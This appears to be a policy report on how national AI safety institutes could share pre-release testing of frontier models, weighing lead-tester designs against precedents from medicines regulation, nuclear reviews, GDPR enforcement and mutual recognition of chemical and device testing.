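When governments test one after another, the second has only the time the first leaves before release. The 30 days in the June executive order include about 21 weekdays. If a developer gives the US a model at the start of that period and the review takes 10 weekdays, AISI has 11 left, enough for what it calls a standard test. If the review takes 20, AISI has one. The developer could postpone the launch to give AISI more time, but the delay would cost it money, and the US government would have no reason to insist on it.

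A review also has a clearer end than the condition the US official described. Evaluators can finish a test in two weeks, but securing a country's systems may take months or never be finished. Two British government pilots alone used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, according to NDTV Profit. If foreign testers have to wait for that many flaws to be fixed, they may not get the model before its release.

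With Mythos 5.1, AISI lost access rather than time. AISI still could not use the model after the launch, and Anthropic replaced it about ten weeks later. An institute that gets a model when its successor is almost ready can still learn from it, but the developer has little reason to act on the findings.

A home government can test first and then let all the others test at the same time. Suppose ten governments each need 20 business days, as in the earlier invented example. If the US tests first and the other nine then start together, the tests take 40 business days, compared with 20 if all ten start at once and 200 if they go one after another. The delay is much longer if the US government approves each foreign institute separately.

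### Governments with less to offer than Britain

Britain had several advantages when it asked for its access back. AISI is the best-funded institute of its kind, it had tested American models for two years, and its findings are useful to the companies and to Washington. Prime Minister Andy Burnham had met Trump two days before Politico's report, Britain was about to take over the G20 presidency, and the king also helped. Even so, six weeks passed between the release of Mythos 5.1 and Narayan's announcement.

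A government with a new institute does not have this record. Australia's memorandum with Anthropic has no legal effect and would not have helped against the June order. Two members of the Dutch parliament asked their government about that order on 17 June. *Antwoord op vragen van de leden Oualhadj en El Boujdaini* (Aerdts, 2026), the government's reply, is dated 31 August, two months after the controls ended.

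The US could also use access as a bargaining tool, offering early testing to governments that cooperate on other matters and delaying it for those that don't. The sources contain no evidence that it has done so with AISI's counterparts, but its June exemption for "certain trusted partners" shows that it can open access for some organisations and not others. Institutes that fear losing access might avoid criticising American policy or companies, which would make them less useful as an independent check.

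Narayan responded that Britain should develop more technology of its own, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Few countries can afford to build a frontier model. A government could more cheaply test open-weight models instead, but it would learn only roughly what a closed model could do, several months late, and nothing about that model's safeguards.

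### Would the EU's powers make a difference?

The EU AI Office has the legal power to demand access to a model, so a developer that refused at Washington's request could face a fine. If the model is already on sale in Europe, a request alone would therefore probably not persuade the developer to refuse. The US would have to issue a binding order, as it did in June. The developer would then face conflicting laws, unless it withdrew the model from Europe.

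The power probably helps much less with unreleased models. It may not apply until a model goes on the European market, and a model that a developer offers only to American organisations may never reach that market. If so, the Act gave the EU AI Office no claim to Mythos 5.1, and a home government could keep a model from Europe's regulators by keeping it off the European market.

The EU's experience with Mythos 5 was closer to Britain's than one would expect from its legal powers. Anthropic proposed access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. Negotiations over the type and scope of that access lasted months, and the US restrictions complicated them, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, but it did not get Mythos 5.1, which was already out.

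The Commission credited "constructive engagement with Anthropic" rather than its new powers, which had been in force for less than six weeks. ENISA is also a separate body from the EU AI Office, so the case doesn't show what a formal demand from the office would achieve. The threat of one may strengthen the EU's position in later negotiations, because a developer that wants to sell a model to Europeans will eventually have to deal with the office. Britain has no such law, but in November it got a test before release, which European law doesn't clearly provide.

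## Could one institute test on behalf of the others?

A lead tester is one institute that runs or coordinates tests of a model on behalf of several governments. It could spare a developer most of the repeated work that ten separate testers would cause, and it could tell governments with small institutes more than they can find out alone. But those governments would depend on the lead's skill, honesty and access to the model. Regulators of medicines, nuclear reactors and personal data already share work in similar ways. Their experience suggests that a lead works best when a second team checks its work and the other governments can act if the lead fails to.

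The Network has not announced a lead tester for any model. Proposals so far cover only parts of the idea, such as sharing results or dividing up research.

### Five ways to divide the work

In the simplest design, governments agree on one lead institute for each model. The developer signs one agreement and gives that institute access. The institute tests the model, discusses its findings with the developer and writes a report for the other governments, which may not see the records behind it. Each government then decides how to respond, for example whether to warn its hospitals. Where testing is voluntary, the developer still decides whether to release the model.

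In the earlier invented example, ten separate testers required 360 person-days of work from the developer per model. A single lead would require 90. Only the lead institute would hold the developer's secrets, unless the others asked for the full records. But if the lead missed a flaw, no other government would have a chance to find it before release.

Adan, Guest and Araujo propose part of this design in their 2024 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They want institutes to share some test results, so that all of them understand the risks even if only some have access to models. They also say it might be wasteful for every country to set up its own institute, and mention regional institutes as an alternative. Under their proposal, the Network would have a secretariat with permanent seats, probably for the United States and Britain, and rotating seats for other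 core members. But their membership tiers determine who votes and who sees shared material, not who tests which model.

Governments could add a reviewer from another country. The lead tests the model as before, while the reviewer reads the full records, checks a sample of the results and can ask for further tests. The other governments get a report that includes any disagreement between the two. If the reviewer works only from records, the developer still deals with a single tester. If the reviewer also gets access to the model, it can find flaws that the lead's methods can't reveal, but the developer's work rises from 90 to 120 person-days.

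Another option is to split the work by risk area. One institute might test for help with cyberattacks, another for help with biological weapons, and a third for fraud in several languages. Each gets the model and sees the full results in its own area, and the governments exchange reports. CAISI and AISI did something like this with ChatGPT Agent. In the invented example, if five institutes together did one full set of tests, the developer would need 130 person-days: 60 for preparation, 50 for five agreements and security checks, and 20 for support. It would need 210 if each institute tested everything. A split could miss risks that span two areas. For example, an AI agent might hack a laboratory supplier to obtain a pathogen, and the cyber and biological weapons institutes might each assume that the other had tested for this.

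*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford policy brief, suggests dividing the work between AISI and the EU AI Office, with clear policies on "who evaluates which systems". AISI might lead on new test methods and frontier capabilities, while the EU AI Office focused on standardising evaluations and fitting them into regulation. AISI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could also help developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. When the brief came out, AISI had evaluated 16 models and the EU AI Office had evaluated none, so the office would have gained more from AISI's tests than it could offer in return.

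The brief even suggests that the two bodies recognise each other's results. But it recommends that they work separately on evaluations that involve sensitive information or model access, such as pre-release tests for national security threats. Those evaluations require the most work from developers, so this division would save them little. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that specialisation is unfair if one side's results are useful only in its own country.

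A joint team would bring in evaluators from several institutes under one agreement. They would share one connection to the model, see the same results and write one report. The developer would answer each question only once, and each government would still make its own decision. But the developer would have to trust staff from every participating government, and the team could not easily run classified tests. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest joint evaluations, but mainly for models already on the market. They also suggest that AISI and the EU AI Office pay for researchers to spend time in each other's offices, which would be a modest first step.

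Finally, governments could use a shared outside body. Ten governments and five developers would then need 15 agreements instead of 50. Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, describe how such a body might work:

1. A developer applies to the consortium before it trains a new model.
2. The consortium decides, mainly from the model's scale, whether it needs the most cautious kind of testing.
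3. The consortium assigns the tests to accredited evaluators according to what each does best.
4. Each evaluator writes a report and recommends approving or rejecting the model.

The consortium would assign the evaluators, because a developer that could choose its own might pick the most lenient. It might also hide their identities from the developer so that evaluators don't fear losing future work, though Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt this is realistic in such a small field. They leave open who would pay and how the consortium would make decisions. Developers and evaluators could both be members, which creates a conflict of interest, and the researchers suggest that conflicted members might have no vote. Their proposal is also an argument against a single lead, because they think no one organisation could test a frontier model reliably and want several to take part.

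Scale AI, a private company that sells data and testing services to AI developers, offered a narrower version in 2025, when it announced a partnership with the US institute that is now CAISI. Developers could test a model once with the company and, "if desired", share the results with institutes around the world, so a developer could keep a bad result private. The company named maths, reasoning and coding as test subjects, which are far from the dangerous capabilities that interest governments most. Meta, itself a developer, bought 49% of Scale AI later that year, so a shared private tester may not stay independent of the companies it tests.

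| Design | Who gets the model | Who sees the full records | Who decides how to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lead | The lead | The lead | Each government, from the lead's report |
| Lead with second reviewer | The lead, and sometimes the reviewer | Both | Each government, from both opinions |
| Split by risk area | One institute per area | Each institute, for its own area | Each government, from several reports |
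| Joint team | Staff of several institutes | The whole team | Each government, from a joint report |
| Shared outside body | Evaluators chosen by the body | The body and its evaluators | Each government, unless they give the body that power |

### Who led and who followed in the joint exercises

An institute that always relies on a lead may never learn to do the work itself. Adan and colleagues reviewed the Network's three joint testing exercises and recorded whether each institute had designed tests and whether it had run the models. Their 29 records cover ten institutes in each of the first two exercises and nine in the third, which the United States did not join.

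Seven of the records are blank because the report on the 2024 pilot names only its three leads. In eight of the other 22, the institute led all or part of the exercise, and it ran models in all eight. In the remaining 14, the institute did not lead, and it ran models in only five. Australia did so twice, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office once each.

Kenya's role grew, but not to the point of testing on behalf of the others. Its institute checked Swahili answers in early 2025, then wrote ten new tasks for the July exercise, along with the tools an AI agent would need for them. Singapore ran these tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Kenya was one of four institutes that contributed substantially to the design of that exercise without leading it, and it is the only one of the four with no documented model runs. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part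 in an evaluation gives an institute no authority over how the others carry it out.

This is good evidence of who did what, but weaker evidence that followers become dependent. Running the tests is a large part of leading an exercise, so the leads would be expected to run them. The published reports may also omit some of the followers' work. Lack of money can't fully explain Kenya's role, because Canada, a rich country, has no documented model runs either.

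The institutes' roles also changed quickly. Between February and July 2025, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office went from no recorded model runs to running some of the tests. Japan, by contrast, went from leading part of one exercise to translating and checking answers in the next. Follower institutes can evidently take on a larger role, at least when the purpose of an exercise is to learn.

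Other institutes might find it harder to repeat the lead's tests on unreleased models. The first two exercises used openly available models, so any member with the skill and computing power could repeat a test. If a single lead tested an unreleased model, the other institutes would have no model to run. The exercises may therefore understate how much those institutes would come to depend on the lead.

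Adan and colleagues propose conditions that would give participants more control. Each participant would lead the testing for at least one category of harm, including the scoring, and would have direct access to the model and to computing power. The terms of access would be in writing and last several years, and participants could publish separately and reuse the tools they had helped build. But if every participant had direct access, the developer would again have ten testers to deal with. Institutes could meet most of the other conditions by practising on public models and giving participants control of a few test categories.

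### Two assessors for one medicine

European medicines regulators have long used a lead team and a second team to assess new medicines. A company that wants to sell a new medicine throughout the EU can apply once to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) instead of in every country. The agency's committee for human medicines, which has a member from each EU country, appoints one member as rapporteur, or lead assessor, and another as co-rapporteur. Each works with a team of experts, mostly from national agencies. Because the committee chooses the assessors, the company can't pick ones it expects to be lenient.

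Under the traditional timetable, both teams finish an assessment by day 80. The other members comment, and by day 120 the committee sends the company a combined list of questions. The clock stops until the company answers. The whole committee adopts an opinion by day 210, and the European Commission then takes a decision that applies throughout the EU.

Britain's departure from the EU tested this system. British assessors had been rapporteur or co-rapporteur for more than 370 authorised medicines, and by 2018 the EMA had reassigned all of these medicines to other countries. It could do this because those countries had kept skilled assessors. If a lead AI testing institute lost access to a model, as AISI did with Mythos 5.1, other institutes could take over only if they had kept the necessary skills and the developer agreed to work with them.

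The EMA also has more leverage and more time than AI institutes do. A company can't sell its medicine without approval, so it has a strong reason to cooperate with whichever assessors it gets. Its 210-day assessment is about three times as long as the interval between OpenAI's two big releases in the summer of 2026. AI institutes could copy the two assessors and the single list of questions, but they would have to work much faster.

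### Project Orbis and the Access Consortium

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) started Project Orbis in May 2019 so that several countries could review the same cancer drug at about the same time. FDA's *Project Orbis* lists eight partners: the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Israel, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The company first authorises the agencies to exchange its data. The FDA coordinates, but each partner does its own review and makes its own decision. According to *Regulatory Pathways Supporting Expedited Drug Development and Approval in ICH Member Countries*, the regulators have confidentiality agreements and use a common FDA template for their assessments. When Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (HSA) reviews a drug alongside the FDA, it lets the other agencies comment on its questions before sending them to the company, according to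 HSA's *Project Orbis*.

How closely they cooperate depends on when the company applies. Health Canada's *Project Orbis* describes three types:

- Type A is for companies that apply to the partner within 30 days of applying to the FDA. The agencies share reviews and questions and hold joint discussions.
- Type B is for later applications. The partner gets the FDA's review reports and joins some of the meetings.
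- Type C is mainly for drugs that the FDA has already approved. The partner gets the written reports.

*Strengthening the Use of International Collaborative Regulatory Assessments and Regulatory Alignment* (Skerritt, Mayer and Francer, 2025) reports that Type C is the most common type in Project Orbis. Much of Orbis is therefore closer to reliance, in which one authority uses another's assessment as evidence for its own decision, than to a joint review. The Australian regulator also considers its own workload when deciding which type is possible, according to the TGA's *Project Orbis*.

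By September 2024, the FDA had approved 101 cancer treatments or new uses through Orbis, and 88 of those had also been approved by at least one partner. Skerritt and colleagues report Orbis's effect on each partner by comparing its drugs with cancer drugs outside the project. The gap is how long after applying to the FDA the company applied to the partner.

| Partner | Change in gap (days) | Change in review time (days) |
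|---|---|---|
| Australia | −395 | +23 |
| Brazil | −90 | +50 |
| Canada | −165 | −77 |
| Israel | −75 | +2 |
| Singapore | −39 | −94 |
| Switzerland | −233 | −120 |

The gap fell in all six countries, but reviews became faster in only three, so the most consistent benefit of Orbis was that companies applied to the partners sooner. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Orbis takes only drugs that qualify for priority treatment at the FDA, and companies may apply sooner for those anyway.

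In *Effect of Project Orbis participation by the Swiss regulator on submission gaps*, Zosso-Pavic, Li and colleagues (2024) compared 31 applications within Orbis with 41 outside it during the project's first two years in Switzerland. The median submission gap was 33 days within Orbis and 168 outside it, and the median review took 235.5 days within Orbis and 314 outside it. The Swiss and American regulators reached the same decision on 21 of 26 Orbis applications (81%) and on 31 of 41 others (76%). Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator, says in *Project Orbis* (2024) that the project has made the two agencies' decisions more consistent, but with so few applications the difference could easily be chance.

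The Swiss regulator's disagreement with the FDA on five of the 26 is more telling. A partner can work closely with a much larger coordinator and keep its own judgement, provided it does its own review and can refuse the drug. Type C would be a worse template for AI. A drug regulator that gets the American report late can still keep the drug off its market until it is satisfied, but a government usually can't do the same with an AI model if the report arrives after launch, when its citizens may already be using the model.

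The medicines regulators of Australia, Britain, Canada, Singapore and Switzerland share the work of reviewing applications through the Access Consortium. According to Skerritt and colleagues, each agency reviews the administrative and country-specific parts of an application, but usually only one agency reviews each large scientific part. The others check its work and agree on a combined list of questions, and then each country decides for itself. The consortium had approved 60 new substances this way by the end of 2023.

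This resembles splitting the tests by risk area, with a check on each part, and the record is encouraging. The median gap behind the FDA fell by 257 to 374 days in the four countries with figures, though review times fell by only 5 days in Canada and 27 in Australia. But the regulators found the shared reviews too slow to use for Covid-19 medicines and vaccines, and the consortium asks companies to give notice well before they apply. AI institutes that test a model in the last weeks before its launch would need to agree how to divide the work before the model arrived.

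### An early joint review of a reactor

Nuclear regulators have tried a joint review at an earlier stage, before the developer had applied for a licence anywhere. In 2022 the French regulator, ASN, led a review of NUWARD, a small reactor that the largely state-owned French utility EDF was designing. The Finnish and Czech regulators, STUK and SÚJB, took part. The three regulators chose six topics, including the cooling systems and the plan to put two reactors in one plant. EDF gave all three the same information, and each compared the design with its own country's rules. In 2023 they published a joint report on where their expectations agreed and differed.

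The review did not result in any approval, and each regulator could still reach a different conclusion if EDF applied for a licence in its country. Regulators from the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden joined a second phase. In July 2024, EDF abandoned the design for one based on more proven technology.

ASN was the regulator in the designer's home country, so it knew the project best but also had the most obvious conflict of interest. Having two foreign regulators read the same documents reduced that problem without losing the benefit of ASN's knowledge. The change of design also shows a risk of starting early. That risk would be greater in AI, where developers change models up to the last weeks before launch. But much of what the regulators learned about each other's rules did not depend on the design. AI institutes could agree on methods and thresholds using an older model, then spend the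 short time before a launch testing the new one.

No regulator in this review had to approve anything or meet a launch date, so it provides little evidence about how a lead would behave under pressure. European data protection law provides better evidence.

### One lead authority and the delays in Ireland

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since May 2018. A company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with one lead authority, the data protection regulator of the country where it has its main European establishment. The lead investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the lead doesn't accept an objection, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute with a binding decision.

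Apple, Google, Meta and TikTok have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission became the lead regulator for much of the industry. Critics soon accused it of delay. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, reported in 2021 that 98% of the major cases referred to Ireland were unresolved. In May 2021 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to take legal action against Ireland for failing to enforce the GDPR. On the day the law took effect, campaigners had complained about Meta's advertising, and the Irish regulator announced the resulting fines in January 2023, more than four and a half years later.

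The Irish regulator disputed the critics' figures. It argued that the cases were complex, that the companies had procedural rights, and that objections from other authorities took time to resolve. It has since issued several of the largest fines under the GDPR. Slow investigations also don't prove that a regulator wants to protect local employers, since a small office with an enormous caseload would be slow anyway.

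The other authorities did change some outcomes. In 2021 the Irish regulator proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, but the fine was €225 million after the board's decision. In 2023 the regulator proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of Europeans' data to the United States, but the board's decision led to a fine of €1.2 billion. These cases suggest that a lead may be more lenient than the other authorities and that a body with binding powers can correct it. But the board could act only once it had a draft, so it did little to reduce the delays.

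In urgent cases, the GDPR lets another authority take temporary measures in its own country without waiting for the lead authority. Norway, which is outside the EU but applies the GDPR, used this power in July 2023 to ban some of Meta's targeted advertising for three months. That autumn, the board extended the ban to all the countries covered by the law. In 2025, seven years after the law took effect, the EU adopted deadlines for cross-border investigations.

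### If the lead is slow, biased or loses access

If each model went to the institute in its developer's home country, CAISI would be the lead for most frontier models and could easily become a bottleneck. Suppose five developers each release five models a year, and each test occupies one team for 20 business days. CAISI would then have 500 days of testing to fit into about 250 business days, so it would need two teams that were never idle. Releases also bunch together, as on 22 September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI launched three models between them.

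Rotating the lead would spread the load. If ten institutes took turns, each would lead two or three tests a year and get some practice. But a developer would then have to vet ten institutes instead of one, which brings back some of the work that having a single lead is meant to save. The least experienced institute would also sometimes get the most dangerous model. Rotating only the second reviewer would carry less risk, since the lead would still have the experience to run the tests. It would also help to let the reviewer take over if the lead had not started by an agreed date, much as another authority can act in an urgent GDPR case.

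The lead may also favour its home industry. A foreign reviewer would make it harder for the lead to leave out an embarrassing result, especially if the other governments chose the reviewer and both institutes had to publish their disagreements. This safeguard would be weaker than the EU's, because the Network has no body that can overrule a member, as the European Data Protection Board can. The reviewer would also need access that the lead's government couldn't withdraw. If the reviewer could read the records only with American permission, a request like the one in September 2026 would remove the check when it was most needed.

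Governments that hand over the testing could lose the ability to judge it. The medicines examples suggest that they can avoid this only if they keep doing some of the assessment work. The partners in Orbis review drugs themselves, and the EMA's committee relies on assessors from many countries. For AI, institutes could repeat the lead's tests after a model's release, when access is easy and mistakes in the original tests are still worth finding. They could also send staff to work with the lead. Both would cost money, so a government that expected a lead tester to replace its own institute would save less than it had planned.

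The other governments could have a right to ask for more tests, such as tests in their own languages or on software their power companies use. This right would need limits, because if nine governments each asked for two more days of testing and the lead ran these tests one after another, a 20-day test would take 38 days. The lead could combine similar requests and set a deadline for requests before the model arrived. Even then, the right would be of little use if the developer allowed only four days for all the tests, as OpenAI did when SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra.

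Of the five designs, a lead institute with a foreign reviewer seems the best compromise for the most dangerous capabilities. The developer's burden is a third of what it would be with ten testers, even if both institutes get the model, and the design avoids relying on one institute's methods and honesty. For an American model, CAISI and AISI are the obvious pair, since they have the longest records of testing before release. It is less clear which should lead, because CAISI has the stronger claim to access, while AISI has about eight times the funding and fewer reasons to protect an American company.

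## How do other industries accept each other's test results?

A lead tester saves work only if other governments accept its findings. Regulators of chemicals, medicines, software and aircraft have dealt with this problem for decades. Many have agreed on mutual recognition, which means they accept each other's test results, inspections or certificates as their own. Most of the schemes that work are narrow and took years to set up. Their members check each other's testers, and each government keeps some way to refuse a result.

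### Four things a government can recognise

Suppose, as an invented example, that a Korean company wants to sell an electric heater in Canada. Canada could accept any of four things from Korea:

- **Test data.** A Korean laboratory measures how hot the heater gets, and Canada uses the measurements instead of ordering its own. Canadian officials still decide how hot is too hot.
- **The competence of the laboratory.** Canada agrees in advance that certain Korean laboratories can test products against Canadian rules. If one of them reports that the heater passes, Canada lets it in without further tests.
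- **An inspection.** Korean officials visit the factory and judge whether it makes every heater to the same quality, so Canada doesn't send its own inspectors.
- **A final certificate.** Korea concludes that the heater is safe enough to sell, and Canada accepts that conclusion.

Each requires more trust than the one before. A government that accepts data has to believe that the measurements are honest, but it can still draw its own conclusions. If it accepts the laboratory's competence, it also lets someone else decide pass or fail. Inspections involve more judgement, because inspectors choose what to look at and nobody can later see the factory as it was that day. A certificate includes a decision about how much risk is acceptable, which is partly political.

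| What Canada accepts | What it has to trust | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | Honest and accurate measurements | Whether the heater passes |
| Laboratory's competence | Also, that the laboratory applies Canadian rules correctly | What the rules are |
| Inspection | Also, the inspectors' judgement of what they saw | Whether to allow the product |
| Final certificate | Also, Korea's view of acceptable risk | Whether to make an exception |

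In practice these overlap. A government that accepts foreign data also needs to know that the laboratory is competent, so data schemes include laboratory inspections.

Governments can go further and recognise each other's rules. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, found only two examples, the EU's internal market and the arrangement between Australia and New Zealand. Shops in New Zealand can generally sell any product that is legal to sell in Australia, even where the rules differ. But even these close neighbours permanently exclude road vehicles, gas appliances, hazardous substances and medicines from their arrangement.

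### Test data: the OECD's system for chemicals

In the 1970s, some governments found that laboratories had submitted fraudulent safety studies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, responded with common rules for laboratories. These rules also gave governments a reason to trust each other's data.

The system, called Mutual Acceptance of Data, uses two sets of rules. The OECD's Test Guidelines describe how to carry out individual tests, such as those for toxicity. Its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how a laboratory plans, records and archives its studies, so that an inspector can trace a result back to the raw data long afterwards. If a study in one member country follows both, every other member must accept it when assessing the chemical. The OECD's council established this duty in a 1981 decision. *Being signed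 up to the OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement* (2019), by the British medicines regulator MHRA, states that the council's decisions are legally binding on members.

Accepting a study means a government cannot ask the company to repeat it. The OECD (2015) explains that the government can still interpret the results differently, ask for other tests if it needs more information, and keep the chemical off its market. Two countries can therefore read the same rat study and reach opposite decisions about a pesticide.

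Since 1989, OECD rules have also set out how members monitor compliance. Each country with such laboratories runs a programme that inspects them and audits some of their studies. A team of two or three inspectors from other countries evaluates the programme by reading its documents and watching an inspection from start to finish. These evaluations take place every ten years, according to the OECD's *Chemical Safety and Biosafety Progress Report* (2021).

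According to the OECD's *National GLP Compliance Monitoring Programmes*, members don't have to accept data from a country whose monitoring programme has not passed an evaluation. If a country monitors only laboratories that test industrial chemicals, the others can refuse its pesticide studies. Countries outside the OECD have been able to join since 1997, but a newcomer must accept other members' data before they have to accept its own, which gives it a good reason to bring its inspections up to standard.

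Shared evaluations save work. The system covers 38 OECD members and seven other countries. If all 45 had one monitoring programme each and every country evaluated every other, they would need 1,980 evaluations. With one shared evaluation per programme, they would need 45 in ten years, or four or five a year. But a programme could get much worse between evaluations before other countries noticed.

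The OECD has also estimated what the system saves. Its *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, published in 2019, puts the net savings from its chemicals programme at about €309.5 million a year, nearly all of it from tests that companies did not have to repeat. Avoided pesticide tests account for about two-thirds of the gross savings. The calculation for them is:

savings = N × c × (r − 1) × q

N is the number of new pesticides a year (11), c is the cost of testing one (€21.5 million), and r is the average number of regions where companies sell it (3.5). The last term, q, is the share of foreign data that governments would refuse without the system, which the OECD sets at 35%. The result is €207 million.

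The refusal rate is the weakest part of the estimate. It comes from surveys of companies, which benefit from the system, and nobody can observe what governments would do without it. At a rate of 10%, the savings on pesticides would fall to €59 million. The OECD considers its figure conservative because governments would be unlikely to accept so much data produced by unfamiliar methods. It subtracts about €8.4 million in costs for its own staff, other central spending and countries' participation in meetings. It doesn't subtract the cost of laboratory inspections, many of which governments might have to pay for anyway.

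The OECD's earlier estimates of the savings were lower, at about €90 million a year in 1998 and €177 million in 2010. The 2019 figure was higher partly because it was the first to include biocides such as disinfectants, according to APEC's *OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data for Chemicals*, a case study by a forum of Pacific economies. Biocides added about €60 million, nearly half of the rise from 2010 to 2019. More countries had also joined. The OECD's *Chemical safety and biosafety* now puts the savings at about €410 million a year.

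### Laboratories: six sectors in the 1998 US–EU agreement

In the 1990s, American and European business leaders campaigned for something similar across a much wider range of products. Their slogan was "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere", and some estimates put the possible savings at more than $1.5 billion. After four years of negotiations, the United States and the EU signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that applied much the same approach to six sectors.

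Neither side had to change its rules. Under the agreement, testing bodies in the exporting country would, in most sectors, test products against the importing country's rules. For instance, a German laboratory could check a telephone against American requirements, and the United States would accept the result. For medicines, the two sides planned to recognise each other's factory inspections. Each sector had a transition period to build confidence, and either side could suspend a testing body or end the agreement.

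Correia de Brito and colleagues report what had become of the six sectors by 2016:

| Sector | Transition period | Status in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms equipment | 24 months | Working |
| Electromagnetic compatibility (whether devices interfere with each other) | 24 months | Working |
| Recreational boats | 18 months | Not in operation since 2006 |
| Electrical safety | 24 months | Not working |
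| Medicines (factory inspections) | 3 years | Not working |
| Medical devices | 3 years | Not working |

The two working sectors covered only about a fifth of the trade that the negotiators had expected the agreement to include. Progress in those sectors had been quick. By June 2001, the United States had named 23 testing bodies for telecoms and 43 for electromagnetic compatibility. Telecoms was becoming a global market with international standards, and American manufacturers' testing bodies had long subcontracted work to European ones, so the agreement built on existing working relationships.

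In electrical safety, the European and US systems had little to exchange. European manufacturers of ordinary appliances declare for themselves that their products meet the rules, and authorities check products already on the market. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which regulates safety at work, required laboratories to undergo assessment under its own procedures, and Europe had no equivalent. Orgalim, an industry association that wants a new agreement, complains that European makers of machinery and electrical equipment must still apply to an American body for certification before they can sell in the United States.

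Medical devices had a similar problem. Manufacturers in Europe could declare lower-risk devices safe themselves, while the FDA in the United States certified them all. The two sides also sorted devices into somewhat different risk classes, and the annex listed the hundreds of types concerned in a 21-page table. For medicines, the two sides could not agree on one definition of good manufacturing practice, the quality rules for factories. The 1998 medicines annex contained two, according to Arnold & Porter's *Impact of the EU-US Mutual Recognition Agreement on Pharmaceutical Product Inspections* (2017), a law firm advisory.

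Pelkmans and Correia de Brito (2015) conclude in *Transatlantic MRAs* that where rules differ widely at the start, the conditions for recognition can become so restrictive that they defeat its purpose. Regulators also have to be sure, during the talks and afterwards, that nobody is weakening their standards. Problems accumulated in the three sectors that the EU had added in 1995 because its industries were competitive in them and it wanted a balanced deal. Adding them made sense as trade policy, but it gave the regulators no new reason to trust each other. Companies also had alternatives that were often cheaper and faster, such as subcontracting between testing bodies.

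The comparison is useful because the governments, the treaty and the period were the same in all six sectors. But besides having common standards, telecoms equipment is less dangerous than medicines when it is faulty, so regulators had less to lose if a foreign laboratory made a mistake. Six sectors are too few to separate the effect of common standards from the effect of lower risk. The arrangement for recreational boats lapsed even though it had been one of the easier ones to implement, so a good start doesn't guarantee that an arrangement will last.

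Recognition of laboratories may also save less than its supporters expect, even when it works. Correia de Brito and colleagues point out that most of the cost of technical barriers to trade, such as foreign product rules and tests, comes from differences between countries' rules. A company still has to meet the importing country's rules wherever its product is tested. They found that recognition agreements generally have positive effects on trade, but found little evidence on how often companies use them. Governments also need specialist staff to negotiate and maintain the agreements.

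### Factory inspections: how the medicines annex was revived

The medicines part of the agreement eventually worked, after the two sides revised it in 2017. By then, the FDA and European regulators had spent years on joint pilot projects, and Congress had given the FDA clearer authority in 2012 to rely on foreign inspections. The FDA then examined how each EU country's inspectors worked instead of assuming they were all equally good.

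In June 2017, the EU confirmed that the FDA could carry out inspections at a level equivalent to its own. EMA's *EU-US mutual recognition of inspections of medicines manufacturers enters operational phase* (2017) reports that on 1 November the FDA recognised the authorities of eight EU countries, including Britain, and the new annex to the mutual recognition agreement took effect. The FDA had recognised 20 of the 28 EU countries by the end of 2018, and it recognised the last, Slovakia, on 11 July 2019. Agence Europe's *Mutual Recognition Agreement on pharmaceutical inspections finalised* reports that the assessments took five years. The EU had to assess only one American agency, while the FDA had to assess the authorities of 28 countries.

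The FDA and recognised European authorities now normally avoid repeating each other's inspections in the United States and the EU, but either side can still inspect a factory in the other's territory at any time. According to the EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026), European companies also no longer have to repeat quality controls on each batch of human medicines from the United States, provided that they can verify that the batch was made and checked there. This exemption began only on the day the FDA recognised Slovakia, whose assessment was the slowest. The other EU countries had to wait, probably because a batch that enters through one EU country can generally travel to the rest.

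Regulators have extended the scheme in small steps. They added veterinary medicines in 2023, and the FDA finished assessing the European authorities that inspect them on 29 May 2026. Since October 2025, European authorities have been able to rely, case by case, on FDA inspections in other countries, such as India. Human vaccines and products made from human plasma are still outside the scheme almost nine years after the revised annex took effect.

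The FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* says the agency has similar agreements with Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The official accounts list the authorities and products the schemes cover, and this coverage is good evidence that the regulators now trust each other more. The number of inspections avoided would be a better measure of success, but the EMA's account does not give it.

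### Medical devices: one audit for five regulators

For medical devices, the FDA shares inspections differently, through the Medical Device Single Audit Program. One audit of a manufacturer serves the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States. An international forum of regulators began planning the programme in 2012, and it started full operation in January 2017 after a pilot from 2014 to 2016.

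Private organisations carry out the audits. An auditor checks the manufacturer against ISO 13485, an international standard for managing quality, and then against the extra requirements of each country where the manufacturer sells its devices. The auditor does a full audit every three years and smaller ones in between. It grades each problem and must alert the regulators within five working days if it finds a very serious one.

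The manufacturer chooses and pays its auditor, which is a conflict of interest. The regulators therefore inspect the auditing organisations' offices and records, and observe some of their audits. The five regulators share this work, so none of them has to supervise every auditor alone.

Each regulator decides how to use the reports. The FDA accepts them in place of its routine inspections, but still sends its own inspectors if it suspects a particular problem or needs to inspect a factory before approving a high-risk device. In 2019, Canada made the programme compulsory for manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices. Participation numbers are weak evidence that companies prefer the single audit, because those selling in Canada have little choice.

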